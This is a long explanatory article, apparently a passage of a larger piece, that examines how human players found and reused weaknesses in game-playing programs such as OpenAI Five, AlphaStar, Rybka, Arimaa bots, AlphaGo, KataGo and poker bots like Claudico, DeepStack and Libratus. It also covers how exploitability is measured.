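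In an interview that Irpan quotes, N0tail said that OG would win at least one of five more games, and would win "very very reliably" if they could play fifty. He thought the agent handled vision (what each team can see on the map) badly. A player's confidence after a 2–0 loss isn't strong evidence, and OG didn't get to play the fifty games. But five days later, OpenAI let the public play against the agent.

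### The Arena and the team that won ten games

The public event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran from April 18 to 21, 2019. People could play against the agent or with it as a teammate. Irpan had predicted that someone would find a strategy it couldn't handle, and that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

The first human team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to the news site ONE Esports. Their game lasted 45 minutes, and they had 34 kills to the agent's 24. This looks like an ordinary hard-fought game, which a strong team might win without knowing of any particular weakness in the agent.

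The team that won ten games in a row played differently. ONE Esports describes a plan with several parts:

1. The players avoided team fights and split up to attack along different lanes, a tactic known as split pushing.
2. They killed the agent's creeps before these could reach the human base. In Dota, buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent's heroes could do little there on their own.
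3. They used invisibility to escape when the agent's heroes came to kill them, and to attack buildings and get away again.
4. They bought items that damage buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed. The agent didn't return in time to defend it.

The plan turned the game into a race to destroy buildings, in which only the humans could do much damage. OpenAI Five was at its best in large fights, which the humans avoided as much as possible. Quick reactions also help less against an opponent on the other side of the map.

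OpenAI had already noticed a related habit at one stage in training, when all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came near, losing the resources in the other lanes. To counter this, the developers assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving. In a later test that covered only early training, this made little difference. The final agent moved its heroes around the map more than human teams do, so it hadn't simply kept the old habit, but it may never have practised against a well-organised opponent that refused to fight.

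The agent probably failed to defend the Ancient because self-play seldom produced this kind of attack, so it hadn't learned when to break off and return to defend. It did have an incentive to do so, since training rewarded it for the Ancient's health as well as for winning.

Scripted item purchases may have made invisibility harder for OpenAI Five to deal with. People usually respond to invisible heroes by buying items that reveal them, but the agent couldn't choose its own items. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote at the time that the scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training". But he counted invisibility among the things the agent could still learn. Without further training, we can't tell how much the scripted purchases would have limited it.

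Ten consecutive wins are strong evidence that the team could repeat its plan, but there is less evidence that others could copy it. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams seemed to have worked out the best strategy. (Its figures need some caution, because it says 42 teams beat the agent, when 42 is the number of games the agent lost.) Most of the other winning teams won only once. Some may have tried the same plan and carried it out badly, or they may have won by playing well. Nobody published a count of failed attempts, and OpenAI retired the agent from competition after the event, so people could no longer test the plan.

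### AlphaStar and the camera

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against StarCraft II professionals in private before showing it to the public. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* gives the dates. On December 12, 2018, AlphaStar won five games against TLO, who played Protoss, a race he didn't normally use. A week later, after more training, it won five against MaNa, a higher-ranked professional who specialised in Protoss. DeepMind announced these results in a live broadcast on January 24, 2019, during which MaNa beat AlphaStar in one more game.

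The earlier scores are weak evidence of what the two players could have learned. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, describes the opponents in those games as ten agents with different preferred strategies. One relied on large numbers of a unit called the Disruptor, while others preferred Stalkers. A weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not have existed in the next opponent.

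Unlike human players, those agents could also see everything visible to their side across the whole map at once. They couldn't see through the fog that hides enemy units, but they never had to choose between watching a battle and watching their own base. In a Reddit Q&A, the AlphaStar paper's first author, posting as OriolVinyals, said the agents had this view mostly to save computation.

A person who looks away from their base can miss an attack there, but the agents received that information wherever they were acting. Packt Hub reports that the agents "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO, and concludes that the interface didn't cause their wins. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures only how often an agent moved its attention from one part of the map to another.

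For the live game, DeepMind trained a new agent that had to move a camera around the map. MaNa scouted carefully and built a strong force of Immortals, heavily armoured ground units that do well against Stalkers. He harassed the agent's base with a warp prism, a flying transport that can drop units behind the enemy's army and pick them up. The agent kept bringing its main army home to deal with this small threat, which then flew away. This gave MaNa time to build the force that won the game. AI Impacts calls the agent's response a "blatant failure" to manage units sensibly.

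In the comments under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, players argued about at least four possible explanations for MaNa's change from 0–5 to a win. Using a camera might have hurt the agent's play, or the agent might just have been weaker than its predecessors. MaNa also had a better idea of what he was facing, and the warp prism might have caused problems for any version of AlphaStar.

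It's also possible that nothing important had changed. Five straight losses are compatible with MaNa having up to a 45% chance of winning each game, so a win in the sixth wouldn't have been very surprising.

The game gives some support to the tactic as the main cause. An agent that fails because of its camera would probably miss an attack or notice it too late. This one responded to the warp prism but sent far too much of its army each time, which looks like a bad decision based on adequate information. The TL.net report also gives the new agent an estimated rating of more than 7,000, so the camera hadn't ruined its play in general. But an agent with a high average rating can still respond badly to one tactic, and having to divide its attention between two places may have made this response worse. To separate the two causes, MaNa would have had to repeat the harassment many times against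 agents with each kind of view.

Limits on what an agent can see or do affect training as well as the match, so they change how the agent plays. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, TLO said that AlphaStar's style before the limits on its action rate was "a little bit degenerate". It often favoured one type of unit, and a single perfectly executed attack could end the game. He saw more varied strategies soon after DeepMind introduced the limits. They had removed a reason to depend on mechanical precision, and may have exposed the agent to more of the game.

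DeepMind's later version of AlphaStar used a camera and had stricter limits on its actions. Vinyals and colleagues say that its peak action rates were substantially lower than people's, and that computation and network traffic delayed its actions. It played anonymously on the public ladder, and DeepMind (2019) reports that it reached Grandmaster, the top league. This removes most of the doubt about whether AlphaStar could play well with a camera.

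The anonymous ladder results do not show whether the later agent had weaknesses that opponents could exploit repeatedly. Nine of the twelve programs in its training league had searched for such weaknesses, but human opponents on the ladder had little opportunity to do so. A player who had seen MaNa's game and wanted to try his harassment on AlphaStar would first have had to recognise that they were playing AlphaStar.

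### The proposed match between Grok 5 and T1

On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team in League of Legends, a five-against-five game that closely resembles Dota 2. Interface limits are central to the proposal. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), the model would have to watch the game through a camera, with limits on its reaction time and click rate based on average human ability. T1, the reigning world champions, replied that they were ready.

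In December 2025, T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he believed his team could win. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported in April 2026 that the match still had no confirmed date, and there appears to be no later report that it has taken place.

If the match goes ahead under those conditions, a win for Grok would be easier to interpret than AlphaStar's first ten wins. But it would still be an exhibition match, with little time for T1 to test unusual plans.

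### How players found their plans

Most of the plans that beat these agents came from ordinary play. Dota players already knew how to split push, lead creeps away and heal with a magic wand, and StarCraft players knew how to harass a base with a warp prism. A player can think of a split push as one idea and try it in a single game. An exploiter that starts with random actions has almost no chance of assembling one action by action, because OpenAI Five makes around 20,000 decisions in a typical game and a split push runs through thousands of them.

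Players often have to adjust a familiar trick before it works against an agent. Leading away one wave of creeps is normal, but it would be hard to collect dozens of creeps unchallenged against a good human player. Visitors to the booth had been told to win by any means and had no ranking to protect, so they were free to keep going and see what happened.

Many odd ideas fail. SirActionSlacks, a well-known figure in the Dota community, tried to distract the one-on-one agent by rushing it with couriers, but OpenAI reports that this didn't work. Organisers can also rule out an idea before anyone tries it. A commenter on TL.net suggested choosing a random race, so that AlphaStar wouldn't know what to prepare for, and then attacking early. MaNa couldn't use that plan because all his games were Protoss against Protoss.

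Experts weren't always good at predicting who would find a weakness. Blitz, Pajkatt and CC&C all expected Sumail to work out how to beat the one-on-one agent, and Arteezy thought he could. Sumail then lost 6–0 to the latest version, while visitors with lower ratings were winning games at the booth. The visitors may have played an easier version, but they also played over a thousand games between them.

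Players can also learn an agent's strengths, not only its weaknesses, by watching it. OpenAI's semi-professional tester, who had practised against the one-on-one agent for weeks, played Arteezy and surprised him with a strategy he had learned from the agent. Arteezy said that another professional had once used it against him, but that it wasn't common.

During the Arena, players shared their ideas in Reddit threads and on Discord servers set up for the purpose, so it is hard to say who found what. ONE Esports credits the ten-win team with a consistent strategy, but the team may have put it together from other people's suggestions.

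## Chess, Arimaa and Go: matches between experts and engines

The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row could repeat its plan, but nobody showed that other teams could use it. Human wins in board games often leave the same doubt. Four questions help to work out what a win means:

1. Was the program stronger than the best people at the time?
2. Did both sides play on even terms?
3. Did the winner repeat the win?
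4. Could other people copy it?

### Chess: Nakamura against Rybka

Chess engines of the 2000s searched several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula written by people. Much of the score came from material, with a pawn counted as 1, a knight or bishop as about 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. An engine would miss a plan that took more moves to work than it could search, unless the formula scored some early sign of the plan.

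In anti-computer play, people took advantage of this by locking the pawns together so that little could change for dozens of moves, then preparing slowly behind them. Some aimed for a fortress, a set-up that the opponent can't break into even with extra pieces. An engine that relied on counting material could rate such a position as winning and never make progress.

By 2008, the best engines were stronger than any person. Deep Fritz had beaten the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, two years earlier. But in 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in an online game that gave each side three minutes in total. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes how the game went:

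1. Rybka had the white pieces and began with the Grob, a weak opening that moves the g-pawn forward two squares. Nakamura didn't try to punish it. He let the engine gain space until pawns blocked the whole board.
2. He then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. This normally costs about four pawns' worth of material in total, but rooks are almost useless when they have no open lines.
3. A chess game can end in a draw if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. To avoid this, Rybka pushed a pawn and opened the position, which was a serious mistake.
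4. Rybka was by then very short of time and missed a chance to set up a fortress. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate after 271 moves.

The scoring formula probably explains the pawn push. Once the draw is within the search depth, every waiting move scores 0. Suppose the engine's evaluation puts it four pawns ahead and the push loses one pawn. The push then scores +3, so the engine chooses it over a draw, even if it leads to a loss well beyond the search depth. By giving up material, Nakamura had made the engine more likely to reject a draw it should have accepted.

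The short time limit also helped him. Three minutes for 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move, so the same plan might have failed in a slower game.

Nakamura repeatedly used the first part of this plan. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, relays a reader's account of several even faster games between Nakamura, rated 3300, and a computer rated 3600. Nakamura sacrificed material, blocked the position and drew under the 50-move rule. By the Elo formula, a player rated 300 points lower should score only 0.15 points a game, so each draw raised his rating.

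Other masters managed it too. Copeland, who admits his memory is slightly shaky, recalls a player called Rustemov drawing games this way. He says masters found winning methods by trial and error because the engine kept making the same strategic mistakes. But Mackenzie's reader watched several of Nakamura's games and still had no idea how he did it. The method was probably a reusable exploit for masters but of little use to anyone else.

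Rybka also had trouble with a closed position in a handicap match against the grandmaster Vadim Milov, in a game it started without one of its pawns. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* describes how Milov calmly built an attack while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late to respond. In the two games without a material handicap, Milov played White and managed only a loss and a draw. The missing pawn makes his win weaker evidence than Nakamura's, but Rybka's passive play fits the same pattern.

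Engines have improved a great deal since then. They search deeper, and since 2020 Stockfish has scored positions with a neural network, which can learn from examples that a rook behind locked pawns is worth little. Even before that change, the grandmaster Naroditsky wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that Magnus Carlsen would stand no chance against Stockfish or Houdini in a match of four or five games. But an engine can win every match and still misjudge some fortresses.

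### Arimaa: public play before the deciding match

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002 as a game that would be fun for people and hard for computers. It uses a chess set. On each turn, a player takes up to four steps with one or more pieces. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones, and a player loses any piece left undefended on one of four trap squares. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board.

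Arimaa has about 17,000 legal moves per turn on average, according to Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, and this makes searching ahead difficult. The board changes slowly, so people can plan well in advance.

From 2004, Syed offered a prize of at least $10,000 for a program that could beat chosen human players on an ordinary computer. *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb* sets out the rules for the first year, which combined public play with a formal match. To qualify, a program had to play at least 20 rated games in an online gameroom. At least six of these had to be against people, with at least three different human opponents, and games against the program's developers didn't count. The program also had to play at full strength.

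The four highest-rated programs then entered a play-off. From that point, nobody could change them by hand, but they could learn automatically. Between the eight games of the match, the human player could study past games. Afterwards, the organisers let people play the programs in the gameroom so that the next year's players could practise against them.

David Fotland's program Bomb was the first to face this arrangement. Fotland (2015) recalls that it won the first five computer competitions and lost to the humans all five times. The yearly scores on *The Arimaa Challenge* total 40 human wins and three losses in those matches. Fotland stopped working on Arimaa after 2005, so people had plenty of time to study Bomb before they beat it 9–0 in 2008. But they had already won 8–0 in 2004, so the scores could hardly show any benefit from practice.

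Wu describes one weakness that people found in most strong Arimaa programs. A player in a hopeless position would give away several pieces and, while the program captured them, start an attack with a rabbit in one corner. Since pieces move slowly, most of the program's extra material was too far away to help, and it could lose a game it should have won. Players called this tactic a "swindle".

These programs mostly added up separate scores for material, position and threats, so enough captured pieces could outweigh a dangerous attack. Wu changed the calculation in his own program, Sharp. It estimated the chance g that Gold would win soon through an immediate attack, the chance s that Silver would, and the chance p that Gold would win if the game went on. Gold's overall chance was then

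$$g + p(1 - g - s)$$

If Sharp is playing Gold and has no immediate attack, g is 0. A safe move gives p = 0.95 and s = 0.02, for an overall chance of 93%. Taking another piece raises p to 0.98 but lets Silver attack, which raises s to 0.30. The overall chance falls to 69%, so Sharp makes the safe move.

The change made Sharp noticeably harder to swindle in some positions, but it added only about 15 Elo points in games against other versions of Sharp, where attempted swindles would have been rare.

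Sharp shows a wider gap between its rating gains against itself and against others. Before the 2014 competition, it gained about 200 points in tests against older versions, but its rating on the Arimaa site at two minutes a move had risen by only 55 since 2012. In 2015, it gained about 400 points in the tests and 315 on the site. The tests used faster time limits than the rated games, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

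People won every Arimaa Challenge match up to 2014, and 82 of the 97 games. In 2015, Sharp won 28 of 30 screening games against human players, then beat the three chosen defenders 7–2. The challenge ended on April 18, and Sharp's developer, David Wu, received the prize, which Chessprogramming wiki's *David J. Wu* gives as $12,000.

Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck. If the two sides had been equally strong, Sharp would have had a 9% chance of winning at least seven of nine games. He described Sharp as competitive with the top players or favoured against them, but not yet clearly dominant. That July, a group that included many top players began a game against Sharp at one move a week. Sharp had some human help, but Wu considered the group the likely favourite.

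Public play let people find and practise swindles, and it gave developers games to learn from. But most of the programs that people swindled were weaker than the best humans. By the time a program was about as strong as the best humans, its developer had dealt with the best-known trick, and the screening games didn't give the defenders a new one that could keep them from losing the match.

### Lee Sedol's win and AlphaGo Master's 60 games

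In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 without a handicap. Lee won game 4. He was behind when he played move 78, a wedge into AlphaGo's position in the centre. DeepMind said that AlphaGo's network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. AlphaGo's value network still put the program's chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and the estimate dropped only around move 87. AlphaGo played several poor moves after that and resigned after Lee's move 180.

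AlphaGo's network assigned move 78 a low probability, which helps explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for it, since the search explores unlikely moves less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo still overestimated its chances for several moves after Lee played it, when it could search from the new position. Later analysis by professionals suggested that the move, a wedge, would have failed against the best reply.

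Lee lost the fifth game. He hadn't found a way to steer other games into a similar position, and nobody else could look for one because DeepMind never released the program. His win proves that AlphaGo could badly misjudge a position on even terms, but not that anyone could make it do so regularly.

A newer version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 fast games online against leading professionals around New Year 2017 and won them all. DeepMind didn't reveal that the player was AlphaGo until the series was nearly over. Most opponents played it only once or a few times and had seconds to choose each move, so they had little chance to study it. In May 2017, AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

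Master's unbeaten run gives people no win to repeat, but it doesn't rule out a rare exploit. People learned to beat KataGo with the cyclic attack, the capture of a large ring of stones, only after an automated exploiter had found it, and it is unknown whether Master had the same weakness.

### Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo

David Wu, who wrote Sharp, also wrote KataGo. In July 2026, KataGo played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, to mark ten years since Lee's match. Shin said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. He therefore received a two-stone handicap, with two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move.

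| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The handicap was worth about 18.5 points, and Shin began with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He also had more time, with five hours a game followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

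*Một 'bước đi thần thánh' vượt xa trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, notes that KataGo already had an excellent record against professionals, even when they received a two-stone handicap. Before the second game, Shin Jin-seo said he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with the same head start, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

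Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and he said he planned to avoid fighting as much as possible. This makes sense with a large lead, because a quiet game gives the weaker player fewer chances to make a big mistake, and Shin could lose a point here and there and still be ahead.

The plan failed in the first game. Shin struggled with an unfamiliar move in the opening, then lost the rest of his lead through a mistake in the lower right. In the second game, he and KataGo followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that settled about a quarter of the board. This left KataGo less of the board to complicate, though accounts differ on which side led the game into the sequence.

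He then departed from his plan at move 102, cutting a large group of KataGo's stones in two and starting a fight in the centre. Shin told Korea JoongAng Daily that he had checked the clock first and wouldn't have made the cut if he had been short of time. This was one of the key decisions of the series, and it depended on time limits that gave him hours and KataGo seconds. In the third game, he went back to building territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

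After the series, Shin told The Korea Times that he still wasn't confident that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones. His caution is reasonable, since two wins in three games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. He also said that his result didn't compare with Lee's win.

Shin did name one weakness, that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A person giving a handicap often plays a dubious move, hoping that a weaker opponent will answer it badly. Self-play may have taught KataGo to avoid such gambles, because the copies it played against would usually find the right answer. Avoiding them could make a handicap easier to defend against KataGo, but the weakness was Shin's impression and the series didn't test it.

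None of these match reports mentions the cyclic attack, a rule against using it, or which version of KataGo played. KataGo's training had included positions from the attack for years, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes variants of the attack that still worked. It is therefore unclear whether the organisers used a more resistant network or whether Shin could have tried the attack. The accounts of his two wins don't suggest that he tried it, since the attack works by capturing a very large group and Shin won by protecting a head start until the points were counted.

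### What the different wins are evidence of

| Case | Program stronger than people? | Even terms? | Win repeated? | Copied by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura against Rybka | yes | yes, but very fast | draws often; wins less clear | by other masters, from memory |
| Swindles in Arimaa | mostly not | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee against AlphaGo, game 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes, but fast | no human win | no human win |
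| Shin against KataGo | yes | no | two wins in three games | no known case |

A win by good play, such as Lee's, shows that a program made a mistake a strong opponent could punish, and it counts towards the program's average loss rate. It is much less useful for predicting the next game, because the same kind of position may never come up again.

A reusable exploit should work again in the next game. If masters can block the position against a frozen engine today, they should be able to do it tomorrow, and other masters can test this.

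A handicap win is evidence about the size of the gap between the two players. Organisers could measure that gap, under the chosen time limits, by adjusting the head start until each side won about half the games. Three games can give only a rough idea of what that head start would be for Shin and KataGo.

By the exploitability formula, Shin's wins don't reveal a weakness in KataGo. With a head start of about 18.5 points, Black almost certainly wins with perfect play, so the value of the game for White is −1. KataGo, playing White, won game 1, which Shin could have avoided losing, and lost the other two, for an average of −1/3. That is better than perfect play could have guaranteed, so the series gives no evidence that KataGo was exploitable.

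KataGo may still have made mistakes in the individual games that would matter on even terms. Because KataGo is open source, anyone who knows which version played can set up those positions and check whether it makes the same moves. Nobody outside DeepMind can run that test on the version of AlphaGo that lost a game to Lee.

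## Poker: professional players and calculated tests

Researchers have calculated exactly how badly a program could lose at one form of poker, which nobody can do for KataGo. For a much larger form of poker, they have a quick test that needs no human players. Some leading programs have lost far more in this test than any comparable program has lost to professionals.

### The game and its unit of measurement

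Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker. Each hand begins with two forced bets, a small blind from one player and a big blind, twice as large, from the other. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three public cards, then a fourth, then a fifth (the "river"), with a round of betting after each step. A player can give up the hand (fold), match the opponent's bet (call), or increase it (raise). If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. In research matches, the big blind is usually 100 chips, and each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips and can bet any amount of them.

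Researchers measure winnings in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), where a game is a single hand and a milli-big-blind is a thousandth of a big blind. Ten mbb/g equal one big blind per 100 hands. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, for an average loss of 750 mbb/g. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

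### Limit hold'em and Cepheus

Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three options. That keeps the game just small enough for a program to compute an exact best response, while the no-limit game is far too large.

An early limit poker program beat professionals, but exact calculation later showed that it was highly exploitable. The program, Polaris, lost to professionals in 2007, but an improved version won three matches against them in 2008, lost two and tied one. Lecture slides from Swarthmore College report that Polaris was later found to be exploitable for roughly a quarter of a big bet per game. That is at least 250 mbb/g, five times the margin a professional hopes for.

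Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) then announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that limit hold'em was "essentially weakly solved". Their program, Cepheus, learned by a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. For each option at each decision, the program keeps a running total, called the option's regret, of how much more that option would have earned than its current policy did. If calling has a regret of 30, raising has 10 and folding has a negative total, the program next calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Its average policy over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. Cepheus used a faster variant that resets negative totals to zero, so an option comes back into use as soon as it starts to do well.

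The computation took over 900 processor-years, and the strategy fills 11 terabytes. Its exploitability is below 1 mbb/g, according to further slides from Swarthmore College. Bowling explains in the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) that someone could play a perfect counter-strategy at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands) and still not be certain of being ahead.

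### Local best response

No-limit programs of the same period relied on abstraction. Their developers built a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bets, such as the size of the pot or all-in (every remaining chip). The program solved this smaller game in advance. During play, it matched the real cards and bets to their nearest equivalents in the smaller game.

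Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling measured the cost of these simplifications in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Their method, local best response, plays ordinary hands against a bot but has access to the bot's exact probability of taking each action with each possible hand. It works as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for every pair of private cards the bot might hold. All pairs that don't include a visible card start out equally likely.
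2. After each action by the bot, it multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the bot would have acted that way with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the bot always raises with two aces but only one time in ten with two fives, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely relative to the fives.
3. It assumes that the bot may fold to its next action, but that otherwise nobody will bet again. This lets it calculate its chance of winning by dealing out every possible set of remaining public cards.
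4. It works out the average gain from calling and from each bet size, and takes the best option. If none has a positive average, it folds.

Suppose the pot holds P chips and calling costs c. A raise of b more chips makes the bot fold with probability F. Against the hands that don't fold, local best response wins with probability w. The average gain is

$$U(b) = F P + (1-F)\big[w(P+b) - (1-w)(c+b)\big]$$

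For example, if the pot holds 1,000 chips, there is no bet to call, and local best response has a 40% chance of winning, then checking (declining to bet) is worth 400 chips. A bet of 1,000 would make the bot fold 60% of the time and leave local best response with a 25% chance of winning against the hands the bot doesn't fold. The bet is worth 600 + 0.4 × (500 − 750) = 500 chips, so local best response bets.

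It plays by the rules of poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, as any exploiter's are. The table shows what it won from three bots, in mbb/g. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and Hyperborean is a University of Alberta entry from 2014.

| Bets available to local best response | Hyperborean | Slumbot | Act1 |
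|---|---|---|---|
| None, only folding or calling | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-sized and all-in, from the third round | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes, from the third round | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| 56 sizes, from the first round | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |

At its best setting, it won more than 3,000 mbb/g from each bot, more than four times what the bots would have lost by folding every hand. Fewer than 24 mbb/g separated the top three programs when they played each other, so the competition did not reveal how exploitable the bots were.

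Most of the loss came from treating different cards as the same. The bots' small games nearly always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so the bots rarely had to round those bets, but they still lost thousands of mbb/g against them. Lisý and Bowling tested another bot that kept every card distinct but had solved the game only for those two bet sizes. It lost 2,403 mbb/g once local best response could use sizes in between.

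Human opponents hadn't exposed weaknesses nearly this large. Their best result against a comparable program was about 92 mbb/g, against Claudico. Lisý and Bowling didn't test Claudico, and its calculations on the river may have made it less exploitable than these three bots. But even if its exploitability was only 1,000 mbb/g, four of the best players in the world won less than a tenth of what an ideal opponent could have won on average.

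### Claudico: bets between the stored sizes

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands against each of Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk over two weeks in April and May 2015. The contest used mirrored cards in separate rooms. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, describes what went wrong for the program in particular hands.

When a player bet an amount that Claudico hadn't stored, it chose at random between the nearest stored sizes on either side. With A as the smaller, B as the larger and x as the real bet, all as fractions of the pot, it chose A with probability

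$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

If a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, x is 0.2. When the nearest stored options are a check (0) and a quarter of the pot (0.25), the formula gives 1/6, so Claudico would respond one time in six as if its opponent hadn't bet.

Such errors built up during a hand. In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four and had put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but it had rounded a raise down and was playing as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded, although it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about 33% against its opponent's actual cards. In another hand, it put in three quarters of its chips and then folded a strong hand because it had treated a small raise as a call. The formula had only a 3% chance of producing that mistake.

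The designers knew that rounding was imperfect, and had published the formula two years earlier. But they had tested Claudico only against other programs, and Ganzfried writes that they had no idea what to expect against players of this standard. Polk seems to have considered the rounding Claudico's biggest weakness. A player who knows about it can choose bet sizes to cause misjudgements, which other programs with fixed strategies wouldn't do.

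The players and designers also noticed a problem with Claudico's very large bluffs. In one hand it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 when the public cards included three spades and it held none. Holding a spade would have made the bluff safer, because the opponent would have been less likely to have a flush. Claudico's calculations on the river didn't fully account for this, and the team removed the large bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that the players' analysis had found the large bets were making money for Claudico. The flaw in how Claudico chose its bluffs was real, but removing the large bets may have made the program weaker.

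### DeepStack: no rounding

DeepStack, built mainly at the University of Alberta, works out its strategy during play instead of storing a complete one. Each time it has to act, it solves a small part of the game, starting from the actual pot and public cards, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the play that follows. Because it starts from the actual pot, it does not need to round an opponent's bet.

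In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online. Organisers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered the top three finishers prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 players completed all 3,000 hands, and the 33 played 44,852 between them. DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), or 486 ± 40 after the AIVAT correction for luck.

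The correction made a large difference for individual players. The top finisher, Martin Sturc, won 515 mbb/g against DeepStack, but AIVAT estimated that he would have lost 70 mbb/g with average luck. The margin of error on that estimate was 119 mbb/g, so the result doesn't rule out a true edge of nearly 50 mbb/g, which would earn a professional a good living.

The builders of Libratus, a rival program, objected to the choice of opponents. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls them "non-elite" and notes that DeepStack never defeated earlier top programs. The objection to the opponents has some merit, because the average loss of 486 mbb/g includes players who lost more than 1,000, while the six best finishers lost only 70 to 212.

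Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack with local best response, which doesn't depend on who the human players were. Local best response lost to DeepStack at every setting, by 383 to 775 mbb/g. At the same settings it had won hundreds or thousands of mbb/g from the competition bots, so DeepStack clearly avoided those bots' faults. DeepStack's true exploitability remains unknown.

### Libratus: repairs overnight

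A program that solves only part of a poker game can create a new weakness while fixing an old one. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can either sell the coin, which is worth $0.50 on heads and −$0.50 on tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 wins $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right.

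If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells when the coin lands heads and lets player 2 guess when it lands tails, for an average gain of $0.75. Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, which holds player 1's average gain to zero. Swapping the two sale prices also swaps these probabilities, although the guessing game is the same.

A program that solves only the guessing game must therefore assume how player 1 reached it. Suppose it assumes that player 1 offers a guess three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Heads is then more likely, so the program always guesses heads, and player 1 can earn $0.75 by changing strategy.

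Claudico made this type of assumption when it solved the river. Polk thought the river was the strongest part of its game, but that doesn't rule out a hidden weakness. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* tested unsafe solving in poker games small enough to calculate a strategy's exploitability. Unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/g in one game and lowered it from 91 to 6 in another. Their program, Libratus, used a safer method. While solving, it gave the opponent the option of taking each hand's estimated value under the original strategy, so the new strategy had to do about as well against every hand. This method reduced exploitability in all three games they tried.

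Libratus also computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand when an opponent made an unusual bet in the later rounds. In a small test game, this reduced exploitability to 119 mbb/g, compared with 1,465 mbb/g when bets were rounded. But in the first two rounds, Libratus mostly followed a stored strategy and still rounded bets, though it had many more sizes to round them to.

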